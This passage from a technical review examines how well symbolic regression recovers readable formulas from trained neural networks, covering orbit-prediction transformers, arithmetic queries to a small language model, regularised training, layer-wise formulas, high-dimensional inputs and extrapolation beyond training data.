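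Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but most likely its predictions followed no short law in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$. Three of the five formulas omit the distance, and those three can only vary between 0.54 and 1 times a constant, while the true force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Either the predicted forces hardly depended on distance or the formulas fitted them badly. A search always returns its best attempt, even when the data follow no short formula, and that attempt will change with the sample. The formulas also describe the network after its extra training on forces, not its accurate orbit predictions.

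Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear prediction of the coordinates from its internal representation had an R-squared of only 0.86. Without an accurate representation of positions, a network can't compute distances accurately, and so can't compute the force.

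Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They varied how many past positions the network could use and tested which quantities linear functions could recover from its internal activity. With two past positions, these functions recovered the force with an R-squared of about 0.999, but the orbit's shape with only about 0.9. With 100 past positions, they recovered the shape with 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. The networks given 100 positions, which were also more accurate, seem to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses.

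A network can learn something true about orbits without learning a force law, and a search given only masses and distance as inputs cannot express it. A nonsensical formula may mean that the investigator chose the wrong variables. The evidence from Liu and colleagues is also limited, because reading a quantity from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. They suggest adding symbolic regression to search for such quantities, so that no one has to guess them first.

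### When the right formula is on the list

In another test, the search found the right formula, but the selection rule did not choose it. *SymTorch* describes an experiment in which the software prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in strings of six binary digits. The software extracted the number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula that reproduced those numbers.

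For the first three tasks, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but the rule for picking the best formula chose a longer one. For multiplication it chose

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

The paper interprets the extra terms as systematic errors added to mostly correct arithmetic. For roughly four in five values of $x_0$, the fraction in this formula is smaller than 0.1, which changes the answer by less than 0.1%. But for a few whole numbers the denominator is almost zero. At 132, 223 and 933, the fraction exceeds 100 in size, even allowing for rounding in the printed constants, so the formula's answer is off by more than 10%.

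The numbers 132, 223 and 933 have no special role in arithmetic. The model probably gave a few wildly wrong answers, which dominate a squared error, and the search fitted them using a sine in a denominator, which can produce spikes in the right places. If so, the extra term reflects only a few mistakes. An investigator could check by asking the model for more products with these three numbers. If its answers are usually correct, the extra term does not describe the model's general behaviour.

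PySR's selection rule was partly responsible. By default, it rejects any formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest, so it rejects $x_0x_1$ once a longer formula has an error more than a third lower. A longer formula can easily achieve this by fitting one or two extreme answers. Measuring absolute instead of squared error, or scoring the formulas on fresh queries, would make PySR much less likely to reject $x_0x_1$.

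The correct formula for counting, $x_0 + x_1 + \dots + x_5$, was not on the list, and the selected formula uses only the first four digits. The paper suggests a possible link to theoretical results that transformers of limited precision cannot count exactly in arbitrarily long inputs. Those results have little bearing on six-digit strings. There are so few of these strings that an investigator could query them all, as with the six-variable Boolean functions, and would not need a formula.

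### Formulas that predict better than their network

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations for a simplified model of convection. It is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow quickly. *SymTorch* simulated one long trajectory of the system, mixed its three variables into ten, and trained a network to predict how fast the ten were changing. The network compressed the ten variables to three, computed their rates of change with a small inner network of two hidden layers, and expanded the result to ten. PySR then fitted a formula to each of the inner network's three outputs, using addition, subtraction and multiplication.

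The formulas differ from the Lorenz equations partly because the network learned its own coordinates. But two of the three formulas contain cubic terms, such as $x_1x_2^2$, which a linear change of coordinates cannot create because the Lorenz equations contain no products of more than two variables. Those two formulas must therefore be approximations.

The formulas were still useful. On a later stretch of the training trajectory, the network had a mean squared error of 8.18 and the formulas had 15.65. The variance was about 8,631, so both had an R-squared above 0.998. Adjusting the compression and expansion steps to suit the formulas lowered their error to 12.66. But over 200 new trajectories from random starting points, the formulas had a much lower average error than the network, with or without that adjustment. The experimenters suggest that the network had overfitted the one trajectory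 it was trained on.

If a formula is much more accurate than its network on new trajectories, the two must give different outputs on those trajectories. The formula is then a better model of the target but a worse description of what the network computes there, as were the formulas from the 2020 I-Nets.

### Training a network that is easier to express

Owners who control training can make the network simpler before anyone searches for a formula. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that ordinary networks learn functions with many sharp local changes, which short formulas cannot follow. They tested two remedies. One adds to the training error a penalty on the squared length of the gradient at the training points:

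$$\text{training error} + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla\lambda(x_i)\rVert^2$$

This is Jacobian regularisation, named after the table of partial derivatives that contains the gradient. The other, Lipschitz regularisation, penalises how much each layer's weights can stretch an input, which limits the slope everywhere, not just near the data.

The researchers ran 50 trials on each of 20 regression datasets. In every trial they trained an ordinary network, one with a Jacobian penalty and one with a Lipschitz penalty, then used gplearn to fit a formula to each network's predictions. They scored the formulas against real test data. The Jacobian penalty raised the formulas' R-squared by 0.053 on average and the Lipschitz penalty by 0.036, and the average improved on every dataset.

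The typical gain was smaller than these means suggest. Three datasets account for more than half of the Jacobian total, and the median gain is about 0.03. On one of the three, about football players, R-squared rose from 0.11 to 0.33. Many of the formulas remained poor, such as the one for Brazilian house prices, where R-squared went from 0.014 to 0.041. The search was also small, with 1,000 formulas over 10 generations. Dhar and colleagues repeated part of the work with PySR on California house prices and saw the same pattern.

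The smoother networks were less accurate. On the California data, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut the average gradient length from 34.9 to 0.7, but the network's R-squared fell from 0.77 to 0.63. On the concrete strength data, R-squared fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

This does not answer Wetzel's objection. The penalty changes the function the network computes, so the formula fits better partly because that function is simpler. An auditor with a finished network cannot use the penalty. An owner who can retrain should also fit a formula directly to the data, because in Eshbaugh's insurance example a linear model fitted to the data beat one fitted to the network. The main results on the 20 datasets do not include that comparison.

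### Searching for what the formula must preserve

A user can change the search, rather than the network, to protect the property that matters most. Fernandez and Li (2026), in *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods*, did this for a psychological model of quick decisions between two options. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. Its four parameters are how fast evidence builds up ($v$), the distance to the boundaries ($a$), the starting point ($z$) and the time not spent deciding ($t$).

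The network takes the four parameters, a response time and a choice, and returns the logarithm of how probable that response is. Psychologists use such a function to find the parameters that make a person's actual responses most probable. A formula that approximates the network is useful to them only if it reaches its maximum at nearly the same parameters, and its exact value there matters much less.

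Fernandez and Li therefore gave PySR the objective

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(g(x_i) - \lambda(x_i)\big)^2 + \eta\,\big(1 - R(g)\big) + 1000\,B(g)$$

The first term is the usual squared error. To compute $R(g)$, the program takes simulated people with known parameters and estimates one parameter at a time by finding the grid value that maximizes $g$. $R(g)$ increases with the correlation between these estimates and the true values, and subtracts the share of estimates at the edge of the grid. $B(g)$ counts violations of two rules: the formula must contain every input and no free constants.

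They ran 124 searches with five values of the weight $\eta$. To judge the formulas, they estimated the parameters of 60 simulated people, with 1,000 decisions each. A formula passed if, for all four parameters, the estimates correlated above 0.5 with the true values and fewer than half of the estimates were at the limits of the allowed range.

| Weight $\eta$ | Formulas found | Formulas that passed |
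|---|---|---|
| 0 | 968 | 12 (1.2%) |
| 0.3 | 560 | 55 (9.8%) |
| 1 | 486 | 95 (19.5%) |
| 3 | 634 | 99 (15.6%) |
| 10 | 723 | 15 (2.1%) |

The search almost never found a usable formula when recovery had no weight, and it did nearly as badly when recovery had so much weight that the search lost the guidance of the squared error.

The formula that Fernandez and Li highlight has 25 nodes:

$$g = \frac{1}{a}\left[a - (T - t)\left(\left(\frac{a^2e^{-2z}}{T - t} - v\right)^2 + e^{z^2}\right)\right]$$

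Here $T$ is the response time. The formula's squared error against the network is 1.05, about twice the median for all the formulas found, so ordinary symbolic regression would have ranked it poorly. But its estimates correlated with the true parameters at 0.88 or higher, and at 0.90 or higher for 90 other simulated people who were not used to choose it. The network's estimates correlated with the true parameters at 0.98 to 1.00. The formula's main term also resembles a known approximation to the exact solution, which the search was not given.

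Correlation alone would have been a poor test. One formula found by minimizing squared error had correlations between 0.78 and 0.98, but 85% of its estimates of $z$ were at a limit of the allowed range.

Recovery-directed search is similar to Wetzel's gradient matching. Gradient matching ignores the value of the network's output and preserves the shape of its contours, while recovery-directed search gives up some accuracy in the value to preserve the position of the maximum. Both produce formulas that approximate the network poorly by the usual score, but these formulas are still informative about the network as long as the user states which property they preserve.

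For the same reason, the formula cannot fully replace the network. The formula's outputs are not proper probabilities, so the margins of error that a psychologist computes from them may be wrong. Fernandez and Li tested the method only on a model whose exact solution is known. The method is needed more for models without a known exact solution, where a failure would be harder to notice.

### One formula for each layer

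Matching the network's internal steps as well as its final output might seem a more direct reply to Wetzel. If a formula reproduces every layer, there is less room for it to reach the same answers by another route. SRNet, which Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, fits one formula per layer by genetic programming. It describes layer $i$ as

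$$h_i = w_i\, f_i(h_{i-1}) + b_i$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer's formula, $f_i$ returns a single number, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ hold one constant for each unit.

This form makes every unit in a layer a rescaled copy of the same function, so only one number passes from each layer to the next. The units of a real network usually vary in several independent ways, which SRNet can't represent.

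One of the 12 regression tests used a network trained on $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The formula for the whole network was $1.69\sin(x) - 0.01y + 0.002$, which barely depends on $y$. The average of $\cos(y)$ over that range is 0.84, and twice that is 1.68, so the search had in effect replaced $\cos(y)$ with its average. At $y = 1$, this formula overstates the target by more than half.

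Luo and colleagues report errors below 0.1 for all hidden layers and take this as evidence that the formulas represent those layers. But the units' outputs lie between 0 and 1. A unit whose output is spread evenly over that range has a variance of 0.083, so a constant equal to its mean would also have an error below 0.1. Many layers had much smaller errors, but the error for the first layer of the $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$ network, 0.053, was not clearly better than a constant's.

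Combining the layers also makes the result harder to read. For a network trained on $3 + 2.13\ln x$, the combined formula has logarithms and square roots inside tangents, which are themselves inside a sine. Another combined formula was too long to print in the main text.

SRNet also handled five classification tasks, for which it sampled points near the boundary between classes. On mushroom data with 22 inputs, it agreed with the network on 76% of test points. LIME agreed on 94% and MAPLE, another local method, on 98%. Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of inputs, since 1,000 sampled points are very sparse in 22 dimensions.

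SRNet agreed with the network on every test point in census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The printed formulas take three inputs: family relationship, race and capital gains. Whatever their values, the score for high earners is always close to −14 or −15 and the score for low earners close to 14 or 15. The formula puts everyone in the same class, so the network must also have given that class to every sampled point. This does not support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the classification depends only on those three inputs. An auditor who trusted the formula would report that the network uses race to predict income, although the test provides no evidence of whether it does.

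## What happens when the network has many inputs?

Luo and colleagues attributed SRNet's poor result on the mushroom data to the number of inputs. Extra inputs increase the number of formulas a search could try, and they spread a fixed number of queries over a larger space.

### More formulas to search

Every leaf of an expression tree can hold any input or a constant. With $d$ inputs, one kind of constant and the four arithmetic operations, the number of trees with $m$ leaves is

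$$S_m \cdot 4^{m-1} \cdot (d+1)^m$$

where $S_m$ is the number of shapes that a tree with $m$ leaves can take. Such a tree has $2m-1$ nodes.

| Inputs | Trees with 5 nodes | Trees with 11 nodes | Trees with 29 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 864 | 31 million | $10^{22}$ |
| 15 | 131,072 | 720 billion | $8 \times 10^{32}$ |
| 100 | 33 million | $5 \times 10^{16}$ | $8 \times 10^{44}$ |

The number of candidate formulas grows even faster with length than with the number of inputs, and a formula that uses more inputs has to be longer. A formula that uses 15 inputs needs at least 15 leaves and 14 operations to join them, or 29 nodes. PySR's default limit is 30 nodes, so a formula can use at most 15 inputs unless the user raises the limit. For a network with 40 inputs, the default leaves out at least 25.

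The polynomials in the 2022 I-Net comparison allow a more exact count. Before anyone fits a coefficient, the number of ways to choose their terms is:

| Inputs | Possible terms | Terms in the polynomial | Ways to choose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 5 | 3.8 million |
| 10 | 286 | 10 | $9 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 15 | 816 | 15 | $3 \times 10^{31}$ |

With 5,000 formulas per generation and at most 100 generations, gplearn tried at most 500,000 candidates per network. Even if every candidate had been a polynomial with the right number of terms, and no two had used the same terms, they would have covered 13% of the possible sets of terms with 5 inputs and about one in two trillion with 10. This may be one reason why gplearn's lead over the I-Net had shrunk for networks with 15 inputs.

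However, the search is easier than these counts suggest, because it does not have to guess all the terms at once. If each correct term lowers the error by itself, a program can add one term at a time. Trying all 816 terms at each of 15 steps takes about 12,000 trials.

Having many inputs makes the search hard when a correct piece of the formula doesn't improve the fit until the rest is in place. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the network computes $x_1x_2$. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone explains any of the output, so the search has nothing to guide it until it tries the two together. There are 105 pairs and 455 triples to try with 15 inputs, and 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples with 100 inputs.

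### Thinner coverage

If an investigator spreads 5,000 queries evenly over the unit cube, a smaller cube that contains one query on average has sides of 0.014 with 2 inputs, 0.18 with 5, 0.43 with 10, 0.57 with 15 and 0.92 with 100. Covering 15 inputs as densely as 5,000 queries cover 5 inputs would take 125 billion queries.

Whether the gaps between queries matter depends on the function. As explained earlier, 816 well-chosen queries determine a cubic polynomial in 15 variables, however far apart the queries are. For other functions, even dense queries can miss a narrow spike.

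There is little direct evidence on how the number of data points a search needs changes as inputs are added. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) reports how many points, in powers of ten, its program needed for each of 100 physics formulas. Many needed only 10. Newton's law of gravitation, written with nine inputs, needed a million. But a light-scattering formula with six inputs needed 10, and a sum of three products, also with six inputs, needed 100, so the number of inputs alone did not determine how many points the program needed.

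The program probably needed the million points because its tests for regularities only work if the neural network it fits to the data is very accurate. An investigator who already has a network to explain can skip the fitting.

### Using fewer inputs

The simplest remedy is to leave out inputs that hardly matter. Reducing 15 inputs to 5 cuts the number of polynomial terms up to degree three from 816 to 56. To measure how much an input matters, an investigator can vary it while holding the others fixed and record how much the output changes. Dropping inputs that correlate weakly with the output is less reliable, because it would discard both inputs in the $x_1x_2$ example.

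Leaving out an input that matters limits how closely the formula can match the network. For the network that computes roughly $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$, the best formula without $x_1$ is $x_0$. Its mean squared error is 0.029 and the variance of the network's output is 0.112, so R-squared cannot exceed about 0.74, however long the search runs.

Another option is to replace the raw inputs with a few summary quantities. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, did this for a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in a particle accelerator. The network, ParticleNet-Lite, receives the direction, momentum, energy and type of up to 100 particles per jet, over 1,000 numbers in total, and estimates whether a quark or a gluon produced the jet.

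Vent and colleagues examined the 64 numbers the network computes for each jet just before its final layers. Five combinations of these numbers were enough to match the network's full performance. They then looked for known physical quantities that rose and fell with the main combinations, such as the number of particles in the jet and the variety of particle types. They chose seven and trained a small network on those alone.

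They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen quark jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen gluon jet. ParticleNet-Lite scored 0.902, a small network given the seven quantities scored 0.884, and a formula that used only the number of particles scored 0.839. PySR then searched for a formula in the seven quantities. The one that Vent and colleagues prefer has a complexity of 26 and uses five of them:

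$$0.89\tanh^3\!\left(\frac{0.008\,C^2}{D^2\,(C - 0.29)^2} - 0.008\,S\,r + \frac{0.56}{n}\right) + 0.061$$

Here $n$ is the number of particles divided by 100, $S$ measures the variety of particle types, and $r$ describes how the energy is spread around the jet's axis. $D$ describes how unevenly the momentum is divided among the particles, and $C$ combines their momenta with the angles between them. According to Vent and colleagues, the formula performs as well as the small network.

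That is a large simplification, but the formula is only indirect evidence about ParticleNet-Lite. PySR fitted it to the small network, which was trained on the seven quantities, not on ParticleNet-Lite's outputs. Two classifiers can have similar AUCs and still disagree about many individual jets. The details of the formula are also unreliable. Five searches at the same complexity gave five algebraically different formulas with almost the same AUC. As printed, the formula also gives a score of about 0.95 to any jet with $C$ very close to 0.29, whatever its other properties, because the first term becomes huge there.

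Vent and colleagues also show that importance scores can mislead someone choosing inputs. They applied SHAP to a classifier that used a jet's width and number of particles. Narrow jets are typical of quarks, but SHAP scored a small width as evidence for a gluon. The standard version of SHAP varies each input as if it were independent of the others, but jets with more particles tend to be wider. The problem went away when they replaced the width with a quantity nearly unrelated to the number of particles.

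### Splitting the function into parts

If a function of many inputs is a combination of functions of a few inputs each, a program can search for the parts one at a time. AI Feynman, the program that Udrescu and Tegmark describe, tests for such structure before it searches. To check whether a function of two inputs is a product of two one-input functions, it picks fixed values $c_0$ and $c_1$ and tests whether

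$$\lambda(x_0, x_1) = \frac{\lambda(x_0, c_1)\;\lambda(c_0, x_1)}{\lambda(c_0, c_1)}$$

The example network passes this test, apart from its ripples. With $c_0 = c_1 = 0.5$, the right-hand side at $x_0 = 0.4$ and $x_1 = 0.3$ is $0.4 \times 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.32$, which equals $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$ at that point. The program can therefore search for a function of $x_0$ and a function of $x_1$ separately.

Newton's law of gravitation shows how several such steps combine. The nine inputs are the gravitational constant $G$, two masses, and three coordinates for each of the two bodies. The force is $Gm_1m_2$ divided by the squared distance between the bodies, which is the sum of the squared differences in their $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates. AI Feynman finds this formula in four steps:

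1. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program can rewrite the problem in terms of ratios such as $a = m_2/m_1$ and $b = x_2/x_1$. Six ratios replace the nine inputs, and the function becomes $a / \big((b-1)^2 + (c-d)^2 + (e-f)^2\big)$.
2. Adding the same amount to $c$ and $d$ does not change the output, so only their difference matters. The same is true of $e$ and $f$. Four inputs remain: $a$, $b$, $c-d$ and $e-f$.
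3. The function passes the product test, so the program splits it into a function of $a$ and a function of the other three.
4. The function of $a$ is a polynomial. So is the other function once the program takes its reciprocal. The program finds the coefficients of both by solving linear equations.

After AI Feynman split the formulas into smaller problems, none of those problems had more than three inputs. It solved all 100 formulas, while Eureqa, a commercial genetic programming system, solved 71. On a harder set of 20, AI Feynman solved 90% and Eureqa solved 15%. These formulas suit the method well because physical inputs have units and physical laws often have symmetries. A credit model's inputs rarely combine in such simple ways, and Udrescu and Tegmark describe generic functions as nearly impossible for symbolic regression.

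*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) extended the tests to any group of inputs that affects the output only through a single quantity. Suppose a network computes $(x_1 + 2x_2)\,x_3$. Its slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $x_3$ and $2x_3$, so the second is always twice the first, whatever the value of $x_3$. This constant ratio shows that one new variable can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$, even if the formula for that variable is still unknown. This follows from the chain rule, which Wetzel's gradient matching also uses.

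The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of inputs, so Udrescu and colleagues test only groups of two or three. With 15 inputs, that makes 560 groups instead of more than 32,000. The program can find a larger group only if it can build it from smaller ones, as with a sum of four inputs. At each stage, it follows only the most promising split, which keeps the running time roughly proportional to the number of inputs, but it may choose the wrong split.

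Using these tests on a finished network raises two difficulties. First, one of the tests needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network, so Udrescu and colleagues recommend smooth units. Second, the investigator has to decide when a test has passed. AI Feynman accepts a product if the mismatch is less than 10 times the error of the network it has fitted to the data. When the network itself is the thing to explain, there is no fitting error to base a threshold on, so the investigator has to choose how large a mismatch to ignore.

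Splitting also does nothing to shorten a complicated function of one input. Udrescu and colleagues give the example

$$\alpha^3e^{-\alpha}\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha\,\big[\cos\alpha\,\sin^2\alpha - 1\big]\,(\beta - 5)$$

The program separated $\beta$ from $\alpha$, but the part that depends on $\alpha$ was too long for it to find in a reasonable time.

*SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) splits off one variable at a time by holding it nearly constant and fitting a formula to the others. Few rows in a data table share exactly the same value of a variable, so the method uses all the rows within a narrow window. An investigator who can query the network can fix the variable exactly and does not need the window. For the tests on data with no known formula, Montazerin and colleagues followed earlier work and used only datasets with at most 10 inputs. High scores on that kind of benchmark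 are therefore weak evidence of performance on networks with 50 inputs.

### Networks built in separate parts

Some networks already consist of parts that each handle a few inputs. Suppose a quantity has the form $a\big(\sum_j b(x_i, x_j)\big)$, with $N$ candidate formulas for $a$ and $N$ for $b$. A search for the whole function must consider $N^2$ combinations. If one part of a network computes $b$ and another computes $a$, searching for each separately leaves $2N$ candidates. For a million formulas each, that is two million candidates instead of a trillion. This reduction requires the intermediate values, which can be read from the network but not from an ordinary data table.

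Miles Cranmer and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to recover force laws from graph networks, which represent objects as points and their interactions as links. *SymTorch* repeats and extends the experiment. Each simulation has four particles moving in a plane. For every pair, one part of the network takes the two particles' positions, velocities, charges and masses and returns a list of numbers called a message. The network adds the messages that reach each particle, and a second part, $\phi$, turns the total into the particle's acceleration.

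If we ignore mass, the messages should contain the forces. When only one other particle acts, the force is $\phi(m_1)$, where $m_1$ is the message. When two act, the total force is $\phi(m_1 + m_2)$, which must equal $\phi(m_1) + \phi(m_2)$ because forces add, so $\phi$ must be linear. If the message also has exactly as many components as the force, which is two in a plane, $\phi$ can normally be inverted, and each message is a linear transformation of the force.

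With 100 components, many different messages produce the same force, so a single component may not have a readable form. The experimenters tested this by training five versions of the network on each of four force laws. They ran PySR on the two most important message components of each trained network and counted how often it found the right form of the law.

| Version of the network | Correct results out of 8 |
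|---|---|
| 100 components | 4 |
| 100 components, with random noise in the messages | 4 |
| 100 components, with a penalty on large messages | 6 |
| 2 components | 8 |
| 100 components, cut down to 2 during training | 8 |

The count is lenient, because some results counted as correct had an extra small constant or covered only one of the two directions. Still, the difference is clear, and predictive accuracy does not explain it, since the plain 100-component network predicted accelerations about as well as the two versions that scored 8. *SymTorch* states that symbolic regression on the raw data, without the network, fails to recover the forces.

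The experimenters also replaced the raw positions with the differences $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ and the distance $r$, so the search did not have to construct them. Even so, the recovered laws for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ forces lacked the mass of the particle being acted on, because the message part had learned accelerations instead of forces, which gives exactly the same predictions. A modular network therefore makes each part easier to search but does not determine which quantity each part computes.

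Only someone who controls the training can choose such an architecture, so an auditor who receives a finished network benefits only if its designers built it this way.

### Learning which combinations matter

The usual view, which *SymTorch* repeats, is that symbolic regression becomes increasingly intractable as inputs are added. MorphingNet weakens this claim. The 104 cases in which it could have found the true formula, and did so 96 times, came from tables with 5, 20 or 50 inputs. In one case with 50 inputs and a million rows, it returned

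$$y = 0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are weighted sums that together use only four of the inputs.

Each unit in MorphingNet takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, and training adjusts the weights and pushes the useless ones to zero. Because the network never chooses inputs one by one, going from 5 inputs to 50 adds weights but does not multiply the number of formulas to try. When Gao and colleagues restricted each unit in the first layer to a single input, one version of the network reached its target accuracy on 16 of 40 noise-free problems instead of 24, and its typical formula grew from 36 operations to 67.

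The targets in these tests suited this approach well because each was a function of two or three weighted sums of a few inputs. Such targets make coverage much less of a problem, because a thousand points that are sparse in 50 dimensions are dense once only their position on a plane matters. The tables also came from exact formulas, whereas a trained network is likely to have small ripples that depend on many inputs. Gao and colleagues did not test their method on a network's outputs.

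An investigator can check in advance whether a network depends on only a few combinations. Gao and colleagues use this matrix when they simplify their formulas:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla\lambda(x_i)\,\nabla\lambda(x_i)^{\top}$$

If the output depends on only two weighted sums of the inputs, every gradient lies in the same plane, and the average outer product of the gradients is a matrix with at most two nonzero eigenvalues. For a real network, the number of large eigenvalues is roughly the number of weighted sums a formula needs. Someone with the weights can compute the gradients with little computation. Because the matrix is an average over the chosen points, it can miss an input that matters only in a small region.

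### Compressing a layer of a language model

*SymTorch* also describes an attempt to put formulas inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block that takes 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, which is far too many for a search. The experimenters therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations along which the data vary most, and kept 32 combinations of the inputs and 8 of the outputs. PySR then searched for eight formulas, each with up to 32 variables.

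The experimenters measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The unmodified model scored 10.79 on the test text. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced some blocks with formulas, compressed the inputs and outputs but kept the original blocks, or skipped the blocks. They started with the blocks where the change did the least damage.

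| Blocks changed | Formulas | Compression only | Blocks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

The formulas did no more damage than the compression alone, so the experimenters conclude that the compression is the main obstacle. They are right that it accounts for most of the added loss, but this doesn't show that the formulas describe the blocks well. Skipping a single block raises the loss by only 0.12 more than keeping it in compressed form, so a formula that captured almost nothing of what the block does would have scored nearly as well.

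The conclusion also fails for the second layer. When the experimenters treated each layer separately, compressing this one raised perplexity by 4.8, and adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. The search could use reciprocals and exponentials, so a formula that fitted the 6,000 sample points probably produced enormous values on other inputs.

Compression may degrade the model partly because principal component analysis keeps the combinations that vary most, while the block's output could depend strongly on one that varies little. The gradient matrix above would instead choose combinations by their effect on the output, although *SymTorch* does not test this. Either way, a person would struggle to read the formulas, since each variable is a mixture of 1,536 internal numbers. The practical gain was speed, as replacing four blocks made the model 9.8% faster.

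### A formula for one neighbourhood

When no short formula fits the whole function, one may still fit near a single input. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025 and *SymTorch* implements, extends LIME by replacing its linear model with a formula. To explain the network at an input $x^*$, it uses the real data points $x_j$ nearest to $x^*$ and random points $z_i$ scattered around it, and minimises

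$$\sum_i e^{-\lVert x^* - z_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(\lambda(z_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2 + \gamma\sum_j\big(\lambda(x_j) - g(x_j)\big)^2$$

The exponential gives less weight to random points that are farther away, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the real points. By default, the spread of the random points depends on the spread of the real neighbours, so choosing more neighbours gives a formula for a wider region.

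Researchers compared SLIME with LIME on eight datasets with 4 to 108 inputs, at five random points in each. They report that SLIME was consistently better. It was better on average, but their detailed results include exceptions. On census data with 108 inputs, SLIME's probabilities were less accurate than LIME's around two of the five points. The formulas for this dataset each use seven to ten of the inputs.

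The two regression datasets have eight inputs each. LIME's R-squared near the chosen points ranged from −74 to 0.69, and SLIME's from −0.74 to 0.81. SLIME did far better than LIME but still worse than a constant at four of the ten points. The comparison was probably unfair to LIME, because a linear model fitted by least squares to points from the same neighbourhood should do at least about as well as a constant. The experimenters ran LIME with its default settings, which probably fitted it to a much wider region than the one they scored it on. A linear model fitted to SLIME's own points would have been a better test of whether the formulas add anything.

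Local formulas also leave the investigator with a separate answer for every input, and these answers need not share any variables.

### Images

None of these remedies gives a readable formula for an image classifier in terms of its pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a formula under PySR's default limit can include at most 15 of them. Selecting the most important pixels does not help much, because the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. For the same reason, the output is unlikely to split into separate functions of a few pixels each, or to depend on only two or three weighted sums of the pixels.

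Udrescu and colleagues also point out that symbolic regression takes its variables as given, so someone must first reduce high-dimensional data to a few promising variables. An image classifier does some of this work, since its later layers turn the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, and a search could look for a formula that links those numbers to the final answer. The reader would then need to know what the numbers mean. Vent and colleagues could work this out for jets because physicists had already defined dozens of quantities to compare the numbers with, but no such list exists for most photographs.

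## What goes wrong when the training data are unavailable?

An investigator who has a network but not its training data can query it as often as they like, but they don't know which inputs to use. The network returns an output for any input of the right length, and the output for an absurd input looks just like the output for a sensible one.

The researchers in earlier sections mostly knew which inputs were representative, because they had generated the training data or had access to them. *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_{\rm m}$ from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) describes a typical precaution. The researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter the universe contains and used PySR to fit formulas to parts of it. To get representative query points, they took ten input-output pairs from every graph in the training set. Udrescu and colleagues likewise avoid using AI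 Feynman 2.0's network outside its training domain.

### What a network computes beyond its data

Training pushes a network's outputs towards the right answers on the training examples, but, as Gao and colleagues point out, a finite set of examples never determines the outputs on other inputs. Those outputs depend largely on the network's architecture and on how training went.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Each had one hidden layer of 64 units, and they differed in the nonlinear function inside the units. All three fitted the parabola almost exactly between −3 and 3, then went separate ways:

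- The ReLU network carried on roughly along the tangent at the edge of the data, $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ that gives 27, while the target is 36.
- The sigmoid network levelled off, near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other.
- The GELU network, whose units use a smoothed version of ReLU, grew without limit on both sides, but only linearly. At $x = 200$, a GELU network of this kind returned about 1,100, while the target is 40,000.

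An investigator who queried these networks far outside the training range would get three unrelated formulas, even though all three networks had learned the same function from the same data.

As mentioned earlier, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line along any path that leads straight outwards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens. They proved that the slope along a direction $v$ approaches a constant $\beta_v$, in the sense that

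$$\left|\frac{\lambda(tv + hv) - \lambda(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \epsilon$$

once the distance $t$ from the origin is of order $1/\epsilon$. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks of various depths and widths by fitting straight lines to their outputs outside the training range. The R-squared was always above 0.99, so in practice the outputs became linear almost as soon as the data ended. The slope can differ from one direction to another, so with several inputs the result need not be a single linear formula.

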